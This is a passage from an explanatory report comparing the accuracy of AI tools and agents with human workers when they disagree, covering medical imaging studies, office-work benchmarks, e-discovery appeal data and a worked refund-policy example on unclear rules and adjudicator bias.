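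The number of disagreements is large partly because Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues counted any difference in the number, size, location or type of nodules as a disagreement. Of these disagreements, 206 involved only details that didn't affect the patient's risk category. They classified the other 340 as involving "actionable" nodules, which they generally define as at least 6 mm across. But two of their examples of missed actionable nodules measured 4 mm and 2 mm, so some of the 340 may have been minor too.

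The review also favoured the original reports. The radiologists who wrote them had access to the tool's output, so many may have already taken it into account. The adjudicator, one of the study's authors, then saw the report and the tool's output together, and to overrule a report had to decide that a specialist who could have consulted the tool was still wrong. An adjudicator who had read the scans without seeing the report or the tool's output would probably have disagreed with more than two reports.

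Even so, the tool almost certainly did worse than the radiologists. If the adjudicator had wrongly backed the report on 100 scans, the radiologists would still have been right in more than 440 of the disagreements.

The second study used a better reference standard. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool on X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. To set that standard, two senior radiologists agreed on where the fractures were, using the children's earlier X-rays and the reason for each examination. Seven other radiologists then read the images without that information or the tool's answers.

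At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the tool in 86 cases, and they were right in 76 of them (88%). In 52 of those 76, the tool had missed a fracture, and in the other 24 it had marked one that wasn't there. When the tool was right, the radiologists had usually seen a fracture that didn't exist.

An individual radiologist would have had a smaller advantage over the tool. Five people who agree are usually more reliable than one, and the 86 cases leave out those on which the radiologists were more evenly split. The average radiologist correctly classified 83.4% of examinations and the tool 74.8%. For individual images, the gap was 2.5 points (84.6% against 82.1%). A refund agent could similarly lose 88% of its disputes with a near-unanimous group of seven clerks and still be almost as accurate as a typical clerk.

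The tool's disagreements were also useful to the radiologists. When they read the images again with its answers at least eight weeks later, their average accuracy on examinations rose to 90.7%. When they changed their classification of an image to match the tool's, the change was correct 83% of the time. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, which the study couldn't rule out because no comparison group read the images twice without the tool.

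### Brain bleeds that two radiologists missed

In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three AI tools on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. Two radiologists had already read each scan as part of normal care. The first was usually a trainee, and the second was fully qualified and read it within a few days. The researchers reviewed the 385 scans on which either radiologist or any of the tools had reported a possible bleed, and found bleeds in 176.

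| | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second radiologist** | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| **First radiologist** | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| **Aidoc** | 17 | 39 | 56 |
| **Unnamed tool B** | 64 | 94 | 158 |
| **Unnamed tool A** | 68 | 105 | 173 |

Both radiologists had missed eight of the bleeds, but each of the eight was found by at least one tool. Aidoc, the best tool, found six of them. It also found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed.

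Whether Aidoc or the radiologist was right more often depends on which errors we count and which radiologist we compare it with. When Aidoc and the first radiologist disagreed about a scan with a bleed, Aidoc was right 17 times and the radiologist 10 times. Against the second radiologist, Aidoc was right 6 times and wrong 15 times. Aidoc also raised 18 more false alarms than the first radiologist, so it made 11 more errors overall than that radiologist.

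A missed bleed can be much more serious than a false alarm that a radiologist quickly dismisses. Järlevi and colleagues calculate that the first radiologist and Aidoc together could have found 169 of the 176 bleeds, about as many as the second radiologist found alone. This assumes the radiologist would accept every correct alert and reject every false one. If an agent worked alone, nobody would reject its false alarms, so its total errors would matter more.

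The researchers didn't review the 3,517 scans in which both radiologists and all three tools had found no bleed, so any bleed that all five missed remains unknown. The second radiologist's eight misses were found only because a tool had flagged the scans, so the true number could be higher.

### Evidence from office work

Noyan's study of software permissions is closer to office work, although its tasks came from a fictional company. The model was judged right in 10 disagreements and the human in 8, which is effectively a tie because the difference is only 0.3 percentage points across 688 decisions. Many of the human errors involved high-risk permissions, so counting every mistake equally may understate their importance.

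The same model did much worse when it rated the sensitivity of each task's data as low, medium or high. It agreed with Noyan on only 60% of the tasks. Of the 24 disagreements, Noyan judged the human label right in 17 and the model's in 6, with 1 undecided, which put the model 18 percentage points behind the human labels.

The boundary around "medium" was vague, which may explain much of the difference. The vagueness also makes the verdicts less reliable, because Noyan was again judging Noyan's own labels and could easily have favoured the original interpretation.

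Published shadow comparisons that report how many disagreements each side won seem to be rare in office work. None turned up for insurance claims, customer support, content moderation or expense review. The closest studies measure related things:

- **Claims.** *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests language models on insurance claims but doesn't compare them with adjusters in a shadow comparison. Six models were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of claims. They were right about both the decision and the amount in only 48% to 73%.
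- **Content moderation.** Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest uses to estimate how often people see prohibited content. Measured against experts' labels, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. This doesn't show how often the two disagreed or who won.
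- **Expense review.** *Better Bill GPT* (2025) gave language models and human reviewers the same lawyers' invoices and billing guidelines. Both had to find violations, explain them and approve or dispute the bill. Giving both sides the same evidence and rules makes their disagreements easier to interpret.
- **Security tickets.** Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied an agent that investigates security alerts at a university. Analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. But they chose when to use the agent and saw its work before deciding, so this measures acceptance more than accuracy.

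Pinterest's experience also suggests that many moderation disputes are borderline cases. When experts reviewed content that the model had wrongly marked as prohibited, they usually found that it came close to breaking the policy. Counting these cases as model errors is correct under the written policy but exaggerates how badly the model misunderstood the content.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) reports on disagreements between two models, rather than between a model and a human worker, in a home-care company's scheduling system. Researchers trained a small model to imitate another model's decisions about which caregivers to contact. A professional scheduler then reviewed all 77 of their disagreements and 115 agreements without knowing which model had made which decision. In the disagreements, the scheduler sided with the small model 48 times and with the original model 29 times.

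The review also revealed that the small model approved too many unsuitable caregivers, a weakness that didn't show up when it was judged against the original model's labels. It approved 27% of the caregivers the scheduler judged unsuitable, compared with 20% for the original model, but rejected only 2% of those the scheduler judged suitable, compared with 10%. These figures depend on one scheduler's judgement, and the researchers note that people generally approve fewer caregivers than language models do, even when all of them are suitable.

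### Why the results differ so much

The share of disagreements that each side wins is hard to compare between studies because some AI-human pairs disagree much more often than others. The table therefore gives the AI's accuracy minus the human's across all cases, treating the adjudicators' verdicts as correct and undecided cases as ties.

| Comparison | AI's lead, in percentage points | Information | Who decided |
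|---|---|---|---|
| **OneChoice and physicians** | +42 | Same for both | Blinded outside panel |
| **K Health and physicians** | +7 | Physician had more | Two or three physicians, not blinded |
| **Doctronic and clinicians** | +5 | Clinician had more | One physician, not blinded |
| **Model and Noyan, permissions** | +0.3 | Same for both | Noyan |
| **Aidoc and first radiologist** | −0.3 | Radiologist probably had more | Researchers |
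| **Fracture tool and average radiologist** | −9 | Same for both | Two senior radiologists |
| **Model and Noyan, sensitivity** | −18 | Same for both | Noyan |
| **Nodule tool and radiologists** | −83 | Radiologist could see the tool's output | One radiologist who saw both answers |

The task seems to explain a large part of the difference. K Health's AI gained most when physicians had left out a test or referral that a guideline called for. OneChoice's task was also well defined, because the laboratory had already identified the bacterium and tested antibiotics against it. The fracture tool's makers, by contrast, had not specifically trained it on children with fragile bones, and it was much less accurate on them than it had been on other patients in earlier studies.

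Noyan's results are the clearest evidence that the task matters, because both comparisons used the same model, reviewer and sample of office requests. The model did as well as the human on permissions, which had detailed labelling rules, and much worse on sensitivity, which didn't. A refund agent will probably do best on tickets that the written policy settles and that employees get wrong by skipping a check. It will probably do worse when the policy uses words such as "reasonable" without defining them.

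The physicians at Cedars-Sinai and the clinicians using Doctronic could question the patient after the AI had finished, but they still lost more disagreements than they won. The extra information clearly helped in some visits, such as those in which the patient's account changed. In many others, the physician already had the relevant facts and didn't order the recommended test. Similarly, employees who can phone a customer may win the disputes that depend on the call but lose those that depend on a clause they forgot to check.

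The adjudicator's effect is harder to isolate. The blinded panel gave the AI its largest lead, whereas we would expect it to be less favourable to the AI if knowing the source always made reviewers favour AI. Reviewers who knew the source favoured the AI at Doctronic but favoured the radiologists in the lung-nodule study. These studies involved different tasks and tools, and none had blinded and unblinded reviewers rule on the same disagreements, so they can't show how much any of the results would have changed with better blinding.

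The question put to the adjudicator may matter as much as the blinding. The Cedars-Sinai adjudicators graded each side, so they could record that both were acceptable or that both had failed. The Lima results recorded only which side the panel favoured, so even a slight preference counted as a win. The lung-nodule adjudicator had to decide whether an existing report was wrong, which favours the report. A refund shop could get quite different scores from the same 120 disagreements, depending on which of these questions it asked.

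A company should therefore be wary of using these figures to predict how its own agent will do. Even within the Cedars-Sinai clinic, the AI did better more than four times as often as the physician on urinary complaints, but the two did better equally often on vaginal ones. A department that handles late parcels, damaged goods and customs disputes needs separate verdicts for each, because an overall lead could come entirely from the late parcels.

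## When is the rule at fault, and neither party?

In the refund example, the adjudicator accepted both decisions on 24 of the 120 disagreements. The policy may leave some of those choices open on purpose and others through loose wording. A shop that treats loose wording as somebody's mistake will retrain an employee or adjust an agent that did nothing wrong, and the disagreements will continue.

### How to test a rule

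The most direct test is to write the best argument for each decision, using only the policy and the facts on the ticket. An argument fails if it depends on ignoring a definition elsewhere in the policy or on getting a fact wrong. If only one argument holds, the other party made a mistake. If both hold, the case is arguable.

The shop can also have several more employees decide the ticket separately and see whether their decisions differ. Finally, it can group its disagreements by the clause that decided them and look for clauses that account for far more than their share.

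None of these tests is reliable alone. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, used a game to show that disagreement doesn't prove a question is open. They asked eleven well-known figures in electronic discovery, the search for documents in lawsuits, to pick out which of 25 T shapes were taller than they were wide, without a ruler. The players gave nine different sets of answers, and some pairs agreed on only 12% of the shapes. Yet every T had a right answer, because its height and width differed by more than 5%. The players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, and two players who agreed on every shape were both wrong on nine.

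Disagreements can also cluster around a perfectly clear clause if the agent always misreads it. The tests work better in combination:

| Can the text support both decisions? | Do employees split? | Do disagreements cluster on one clause? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | Unclear rule that all the employees learned to read the same way |
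| Yes | Yes | No | Isolated borderline case, or a choice the policy leaves open |
| No | Yes | Yes | Clear rule that is hard to apply or that some employees never learned |
| No | No | Yes | Agent misreads the rule, or employees share a habit that breaks it |
| No | Either | No | One-off mistake |

### Nearly 3,000 appeals

Grossman and Cormack also tried the two-arguments test on real documents from the 2009 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an exercise run by the US standards agency NIST. Teams searched a large collection for documents that answered seven mock legal requests, such as one for anything about shredding or deleting evidence. Law students and contract lawyers coded 49,285 of the documents as responsive or not. The teams could appeal any coding to the "Topic Authority", a senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request.

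The teams appealed 2,976 codings, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652 of them (89%). Grossman and Cormack, like many other participants, expected most of these to be borderline documents. To check, they took a random sample of up to 50 overturned codings for each request and each direction of change, about 600 in all. One of them re-read each document and marked it clearly responsive, clearly not responsive or arguable.

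| Senior lawyer's ruling | Clearly right | Arguable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| **Not responsive** | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Contrary to their prediction, nearly 90% of the overturned codings were clear errors by the first reviewer, and only about 5% were arguable. In the rest, the senior lawyer was clearly wrong. The samples gave small groups of documents as much weight as large ones, but weighting by the number of overturned codings changes the results little, to about 88% first-reviewer errors, 4% arguable and 8% senior-lawyer errors.

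An earlier version of the study, *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (2011), reproduces some of the emails. One writer mentioned "shredding 'till 11am", and the first reviewer coded the message as not responsive to the request about destroying documents, which is hard to defend. In another email, the writer teased a colleague for probably watching "that manly Monday night Football". The football request's guidelines excluded jokes unless they referred to a specific player, team or game, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether this one did.

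Arguable documents made up 20% of one sample, which came from a request about an obscure type of commodity deal, and none of several others. A workplace that found a similar pattern would know which part of its policy to review first.

Clustering was less informative for a request about energy schedules and bids. The first reviewers had coded 1,631 documents as responsive and 4,289 as not responsive. The senior lawyer overturned 882 of the responsive codings but only 50 of the others. Grossman and Cormack found only 4% of the sampled responsive codings arguable and 82% plainly wrong, which suggests that the rule was mostly clear despite the one-sided reversals. A rule that trained reviewers misapply so often may still need rewriting or better teaching, even if a careful reader can apply it correctly.

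### Reading the same documents twice

Grossman was the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents. Cormack re-read the 100 sampled documents and thought that Grossman was clearly wrong on one and that nine were arguable. Grossman then judged those ten again, in random order and without seeing any earlier coding, and confirmed five of the original rulings, reversed three and called two documents arguable.

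These were the ten most doubtful documents out of 100, so changing one's mind on half of them is less alarming than it would be in a random sample. The result mostly supports Cormack's view that they were hard to decide. If an adjudicator sees a disguised ticket again a few weeks later and rules differently, that is therefore another useful sign that the case is arguable.

The re-reading also shows that "arguable" is a matter of judgement. Of the nine documents that Cormack called arguable, Grossman called only one arguable and gave a firm answer on the other eight. Grossman didn't re-read the 90 that Cormack found clear, and might have found some of those arguable. The 5% figure could therefore have been somewhat higher or lower with a different reader.

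### Objections to the 5% figure

Only the participating teams could appeal, and they probably had little reason to spend time on a document that could go either way, so the sample may overrepresent obvious errors. Grossman and Cormack also left out the 324 appeals that failed, where we expect more close calls. Even if all 324 were arguable, only about 15% of all appeals would be.

A larger unknown is how many of the roughly 46,000 unappealed codings were arguable. Grossman and Cormack estimate that about 0.45% of all the documents were arguable, but that figure counts only arguable documents whose coding was appealed. They acknowledge that a bigger study would be needed to count the rest.

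Neither researcher was neutral, because both had taken part in the exercise and had already used its results to argue that software-assisted review can outperform manual review. That argument depends on a reliable answer key, which is easier to defend if disagreements are mostly errors. This is less worrying because they had predicted the opposite result, and they published the documents so that others could check.

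William Webber, who studies information retrieval, also re-examined some of the 2009 results. The e-discovery company OrcaTec (2012) disputed another blogger's reading of that work, in an argument about whether people or software review documents better. A later experiment by Webber is more relevant to unclear rules.

In *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber (2012) had two final-year high-school students review emails for a request about destroying documents. For some emails they had only the one-sentence request, and for others they had a senior lawyer's five pages of guidelines and examples. Agreement between the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52 with the one-sentence request and 0.53 with the guidelines. With the guidelines, one student moved closer to the official answers and the other moved further away, but both changes could have been due to chance.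 Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012) report the same conclusion in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*.

If ambiguity in the short request had caused most of the students' disagreements, the guidelines should have removed some of them. The result therefore fits Grossman and Cormack's explanation, which is human error. It also fits Webber's suggestions that the lawyer may have been unable to put the idea of relevance fully into writing, or that the students may have been unable to keep five pages of instructions in mind. An experiment with two students and one request can't settle which explanation is right, but it is a good reason not to assume that a longer rule is clearer.

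Other evidence points towards real ambiguity. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) cites a study by Webber, Chandar and Carterette, which found that the chance of disagreement about a document depended strongly on its position in a search ranking. e-Discovery Team takes this to mean that relevance is inherently fuzzy. Purely random mistakes would not produce this pattern, but people make more mistakes on difficult documents, so it doesn't rule out human error.

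### Two people reading one policy

Evidence from customer service looks less encouraging at first. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used tau2-bench, a set of tests in which an agent deals with simulated airline or retail customers under a written policy. Im ran 2,160 conversations, then Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 of them. Both had the policy, the full conversation and a record of every change the agent made to the database, but neither saw any automatic scores.

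| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
| Did it change the records when it should have, and only then? | 75% | 0.48 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 65% | 0.32 |
| Did it comply with the policy? (after a meeting) | 74% | 0.31 |

After the first round, the two annotators met once to agree on what "comply" meant. They decided to judge the final outcome, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected the mistake would count as compliant. They then separately judged compliance again. Agreement rose by nine points, but kappa stayed almost the same because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%.

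The annotators found another gap while settling their remaining disputes. The labelling instructions didn't specify whether the agent still had to carry out a request if the customer confirmed it and then ended the chat before the agent acted. The annotators decided that it did and applied the new rule to seven conversations. In both cases, the gap was in the instructions for judging the agent, not in the airline's or shop's policy. A shop handling refunds could have the same problem if it doesn't tell its adjudicators how to treat mistakes the agent has already corrected.

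Im's results also show why a model's consistency doesn't prove that a rule is clear. The main LLM judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of conversations but matched the benchmark's built-in score on only 56.2%. The annotators found 11 conversations in which the agent made a change it should have refused, and the judge passed all 11. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught all 11 when it had the policy, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations the annotators accepted on all three questions. A simple program that checked only whether a change was due and whether one had occurred also caught all 11, and it failed just 2 of the 55.

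Im suggests turning each policy clause into a condition that software can check, and marking the parts that need interpretation. For refunds, software can check whether 30 days have passed once someone has defined the starting date, but it can't check whether a jacket shows "reasonable wear" until someone has explained what that means.

### Why both results can hold

Im's 65% agreement rate is compatible with Grossman and Cormack's finding that about 95% of overturned codings had a clear answer. Im measured how often two people agreed, whereas Grossman and Cormack started with cases on which people had already disagreed. As the T game shows, people can disagree often even when every question has a right answer. Im's annotators had no "arguable" option. They eventually settled all 80 of their disputed labels, but we don't know how many of the disputes came from slips and how many were settled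 by compromise.

The tasks also differed, since deciding whether an email mentions shredding is usually simpler than checking a whole conversation against an airline's policy. Im chose the 120 conversations partly by how the automatic scores had disagreed, so they may have been harder than average.

Probably the most important difference is that the legal exercise had someone with the authority to say what each request meant, while Im's annotators had no airline manager to ask. The TREC Legal Track gave the senior lawyer final responsibility for what counted as responsive, including on grounds of legal strategy, so Webber treats a departure from that lawyer's view as an error rather than a difference of opinion. The teams could also question the lawyers in advance, and according to the TREC Legal Track, those that prepared early reached quicker and more precise agreement on what was relevant.

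Where nobody has that authority, researchers may accept several answers. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) had two more people rejudge the search results for each topic, and treated each person's judgements as equally plausible. The people often disagreed, but the ranking of the search systems stayed stable. Similarly, a shop might identify the better of two agents despite an unclear policy, but still misjudge how accurate each one is. Unlike the researchers, a shop can usually ask a manager with the authority to decide what its policy means.

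### Revising the rule after a disagreement

Ramp's post about its expense agent describes how a company can do this regularly. Ramp is a vendor describing its own product, and the post doesn't report how often labellers agreed or whether policy edits reduced disagreements.

ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), a summary of a company talk, reports that Ramp's team first assumed users' approvals were correct, but then found that some users didn't know the policy, some trusted their employees without checking, and some made lazy decisions, especially at weekends. Finance teams later flagged these decisions as wrong.

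Ramp therefore decided the correct answers itself. Every week, people from product, engineering, design and other departments labelled expenses together, sometimes with 100 more as homework, and Ramp tested the agent against their labels. Ramp also found that the agent often lacked information, such as an employee's job title, which matters if only executives may fly first class. Adding the title fixes that kind of disagreement without changing the policy.

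When customers disagree with the agent, they can edit their expense policy in Ramp's software, and the agent then applies the new text. Ramp argues that a passage that confuses a language model would probably confuse a person too. That is plausible, but a customer should still check whether its own employees disagree about what the passage means. Otherwise it may rewrite a good rule to suit one model's odd reading. Ramp's designers and engineers can also agree on what a customer's policy means without knowing what the customer's finance director wants.

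Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, used disagreements to revise a scoring guide. Their Amazon benchmark tests health agents in conversations with simulated patients. Two language models score each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using 102 criteria. Eight clinicians scored 75 of the conversations without seeing the models' scores.

The clinicians first practiced for three rounds. They scored too generously at first and then overcorrected, so the researchers gave them guides and concrete examples. After the clinicians had scored the real set, the researchers looked for systematic differences between the clinicians' scores and the models' to find and fix ambiguous criteria. A single odd score could be a slip, but repeated differences on one criterion suggest that people and models interpret it differently.

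Vatanparvar and colleagues report that the models' scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the dimension. This was about as good as agreement among the clinicians, or better. But the measure is generous. The pass mark is 3, so a failing 2 and a passing 3 count as agreement. The researchers also describe only one main set of conversations. If they revised the criteria and measured agreement on the same 75 conversations, agreement would probably look better than it would on new ones.

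### "Within 30 days of delivery"

Suppose the refund policy allows returns "within 30 days of delivery", and some customers have parcels sent to a pick-up point. The courier scans the parcel as delivered when it reaches the pick-up point, but the customer may not collect it for another week. Some employees count the 30 days from the scan and others from collection. The agent always counts from the scan.

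The shop sorts its 1,000 tickets by delivery method and by whether the customer wrote close to the limit, here 25 to 45 days after the scan:

| Tickets | Number | Disagreements | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near the limit, home delivery** | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| **Near the limit, pick-up point** | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| **All others** | 850 | 100 | 12% |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

The 30-day rule causes little trouble for home deliveries, so the number 30 isn't the problem. The adjudicators find no definition of "delivery" in the rest of the policy. On 12 of the 14 disputed pick-up tickets, the customer wrote more than 30 days after the scan but within 30 days of collection, so both decisions are defensible. On the other two, the customer was too late by either date, and the employee had miscounted.

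Next, the shop asks eight employees, separately, which date they use. Five say the collection date and three say the scan date. Each may have applied the same method consistently for years. But when the two dates give different answers on a ticket, two employees picked at random will agree only 46% of the time (13 of the 28 possible pairs).

The disagreements show only part of the problem. Suppose the two dates gave different answers on eight more tickets, but the employee happened to count from the scan, as the agent did. Both refused, so the shop recorded eight agreements. Those customers had the same claim as the 12 who got their money back, and they lost only because of who handled the ticket. So once the shop has found an unclear clause, it also needs to check the agreements that fall under it.

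The adjudicators shouldn't choose the date themselves. That is up to the manager responsible for the policy, who should first check whether consumer law already fixes it. Suppose the manager decides to count from collection and writes:

*The customer must ask for a refund no later than the 30th day after receiving the goods. For pick-up points, this means the day the customer collects the parcel. The day of receipt is day 0. If there is no record of collection, ask a supervisor.*

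The new rule text defines the starting point, states how to count and covers missing records. Before anyone applies it, the manager records the correct answers to 30 fresh pick-up tickets near the limit. The agent and two employees who took no part in the rewriting then decide each ticket separately. The shop changes nothing else about the agent, so that it can tell whether the new text made the difference.

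Suppose the agent and the employees now disagree on 2 of the 30 tickets, down from 14, a fall too large to be luck. But on three other tickets they agree with each other and not with the manager. All three orders arrived in several parcels, and the agent and the employees counted from the first parcel, while the manager had meant the last. The shop would have missed this gap in the rule if it had checked only whether the agent and the employees agreed. The manager adds a line about split orders, and the shop repeats the test with new tickets.

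The employees should not discuss the tickets during the test. When Webber's two students reviewed emails together, the kappa between them rose to at least 0.95, but their agreement with the official answers reached only 0.67 to 0.69. One student may just have adopted the other's view. The shop also should not mark the original 12 refunds as the agent's errors, because both decisions were acceptable under the old wording.

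### When employees should be free to differ

Some differences don't require a tighter rule. A customer who asks for a refund on day 33 after two weeks in hospital has missed the deadline, but an employee may sensibly pay anyway. The policy's author can't foresee every case, and a published list of exceptions may encourage people to invent excuses. If the shop always enforced the written limit, its refunds would be more uniform, but it would treat some customers worse.

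Ramp's post is less sympathetic to finance teams that bend the policy, and attributes their leniency partly to "affinity bias", or favouring people one likes. Both views can be right, since leniency lets an employee respond to real hardship but may also reward charming or persistent customers and leave out those who never thought to ask.

A shop can get some idea of which is happening by giving the same late tickets to several employees. Suppose four employees each decide the same 20 tickets. In eight, the customer had been ill or bereaved, and the employees give a refund in 30 of 32 decisions. In the other 12, the customer gave no reason, and the employees give a refund in 12 of 48 decisions, 11 of them by the same person. The employees share a view about illness and bereavement, even though nobody wrote it down. The other refunds mostly depend on who opens the ticket, which is much harder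 to justify to a customer who was refused.

An agent that refuses all 20 follows the policy perfectly but misses something the employees understand about the first eight. The manager could preserve the employees' judgement by allowing them to extend the deadline by up to two weeks for serious personal reasons, without listing the reasons or requiring an extension. Adjudicators would then accept either a refusal or an extension of up to two weeks in such cases, and would mark an employee wrong only for granting a longer extension or one without such a reason.

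## How far can the adjudicator's verdict be trusted?

Adjudicators make mistakes too, and a shadow comparison rarely reveals them. If the refund shop's adjudicators favour the agent by 54 tickets to 36, someone who re-reads the same tickets can only add another opinion. Breast screening is an exception, because the women's later medical records provide a separate check on the verdict.

### Cancers that arbitrators overruled

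In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two people read each mammogram, or breast X-ray, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Colleagues settle disagreements in a further review called arbitration. At some centres, these colleagues review every proposed recall.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the effect of replacing the second reader with an AI made by Google. They took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and checked who had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. After exclusions, mainly of images the AI couldn't process, 45,602 women remained, 723 of them with cancer.

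The study compared the two original human readers with a combination of the first reader and the AI. The two arrangements produced 8,732 cases for arbitration, which 22 qualified readers decided in pairs. The AI had recalled 3,124 women without cancer, and the pairs correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them (74%). But they also overruled it on 93 women with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 were found between screenings, and 52 were found at the next screening, about three years later.

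The pairs therefore overruled the AI's recall 2,400 times. How often they seem to have been right depends on the reference standard:

| Reference standard | Overrulings that appear correct |
|---|---|
| **The arbitrators' own verdicts** | 2,400 (100%) |
| **Cancers found at the original screening** | 2,387 (99.5%) |
| **Cancers found within 39 months** | 2,307 (96.1%) |

Without follow-up, 80 of the 93 cancers would have counted as false alarms that the arbitrators had correctly dismissed. A second panel reading the same images might have dismissed them too.

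Arbitration was 96% accurate, but its mistakes removed most of the AI's advantage. Of the 371 cancers that the original screening had missed, the first reader or the AI flagged 124, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, these numbers fell to 31 and 21. Overall, the arrangement with the AI found 49.2% of all cancers and the human one found 48.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

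Some of the 93 overrulings may have been reasonable at the time. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. A cancer diagnosed three years later may have been barely visible on the earlier image. The arbitrators could compare that image with previous mammograms, which the AI did not use, and may have seen no change. They also knew which opinion was the AI's, and the study can't show whether hiding this would have led them to catch any of the cancers.

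The companion study by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated the workload at five screening services with 115,973 women. Replacing the second reader with the AI raised the number of arbitration reads by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reader time fell by 32.1%, even when each arbitration read was counted as five ordinary reads.

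In the same simulation, the number of cancers flagged before arbitration rose by at least 17.7%. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that arbitrators would discard much of this gain. Google employees co-wrote both studies, though the finding about arbitration is unfavorable to the product. An office could face the same problem if an agent is good at spotting unusual fraud but adjudicators dismiss its warnings because most are false.

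### Random errors and shared blind spots

Suppose the true split in the refund example is 54 to 36 in the agent's favour, and the adjudicator gives some wrong verdicts. Their effect depends on where they fall:

| Wrong verdicts | Agent–employee wins if errors are random | Agent–employee wins if every error favours the employee |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 54–36 | 54–36 |
| **9** | 52–38 | 45–45 |
| **18** | 50–40 | 36–54 |

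Random errors take more wins from the party with more wins, so they tend to narrow its lead. If the adjudicator is wrong on a share r of these tickets, the expected lead is the true lead multiplied by (1 − 2r). At an error rate of 10%, a true lead of 18 tickets becomes an expected lead of about 14. The expected lead switches to the other party only if the adjudicator is wrong more than half the time.

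Far fewer adjudicator errors can change the winner if they all favour one party. If the adjudicator shares the employees' habit of requiring a photograph, and the agent correctly granted 18 claims without one, the adjudicator will count all 18 as agent errors and the employees will appear to win 54 to 36.

The same tendency biases the control sample. When the agent and the employee both refuse a valid claim, this adjudicator confirms the refusal, so the shop underestimates how often both are wrong.

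Medical statisticians have studied the equivalent problem of comparing two tests against an imperfect reference standard. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in accuracy between the tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The same situation arises when an employee's former trainer judges between the employee and an agent, because the trainer's errors are strongly correlated with the employee's but not with the agent's.

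The bias can be large. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of a test that detects 80% of ill people but appears to detect 96% when its results among ill people have a correlation of 0.4 with those of the reference test.

### Testing the adjudicator

The shop can measure an adjudicator's consistency by sending some tickets back a few weeks later, disguised as new ones. An adjudicator who makes random errors on 10% of yes/no tickets will reverse the original verdict on about 18% of the repeated tickets. Some reversals may instead reflect arguable cases, as with the senior lawyer who reversed earlier rulings on a few doubtful documents. But repeat reviews can't reveal a mistake that the adjudicator makes every time.

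Seeded cases, which are tickets with known answers mixed in with the rest, can reveal such a habit. The shop might take a real ticket and move the customer's message from day 12 to day 42, clearly outside the 30-day limit. To test for the photograph habit, it would include damage claims that the policy plainly allows without a photograph.

The adjudicator must not be able to recognise the seeds. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* similarly concealed which eye images software and human graders had disagreed on. Graders from other screening programmes reviewed these images along with a similar number on which the two had agreed, without knowing which were which. This hid the disputes, but the agreed images were not true seeds, because the software and the graders could both have been wrong about them.

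A few seeds give only a rough estimate of the adjudicator's error rate. If an adjudicator gets 4 of 40 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. If the errors are random, an observed lead of 14.4 tickets can be corrected by dividing it by (1 − 2r), where r is the error rate. The corrected lead is 18 if r is 10%, but it could be anything from about 16 to 27 over the plausible range. Tickets whose answers are certain also tend to be easy, so the adjudicator may do worse on real disputes. And if the person who writes the answer key has the photograph habit, an adjudicator with the same habit will be marked correct for it.

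### Panels and discussion

If three adjudicators each make independent errors on 10% of yes/no tickets, their majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8% (3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³). But if all three learned to make the same mistake, the majority vote will repeat it.

Adjudicators also miss things that only one colleague notices. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, by Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Individual specialists had found 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse. Their majority vote had found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

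These figures depend on the answer the specialists reached through discussion being right. One confident specialist could have persuaded the others of a wrong answer. But the discussion clearly helped the specialists discover that they drew the boundaries between grades differently, and they resolved many of their disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions.

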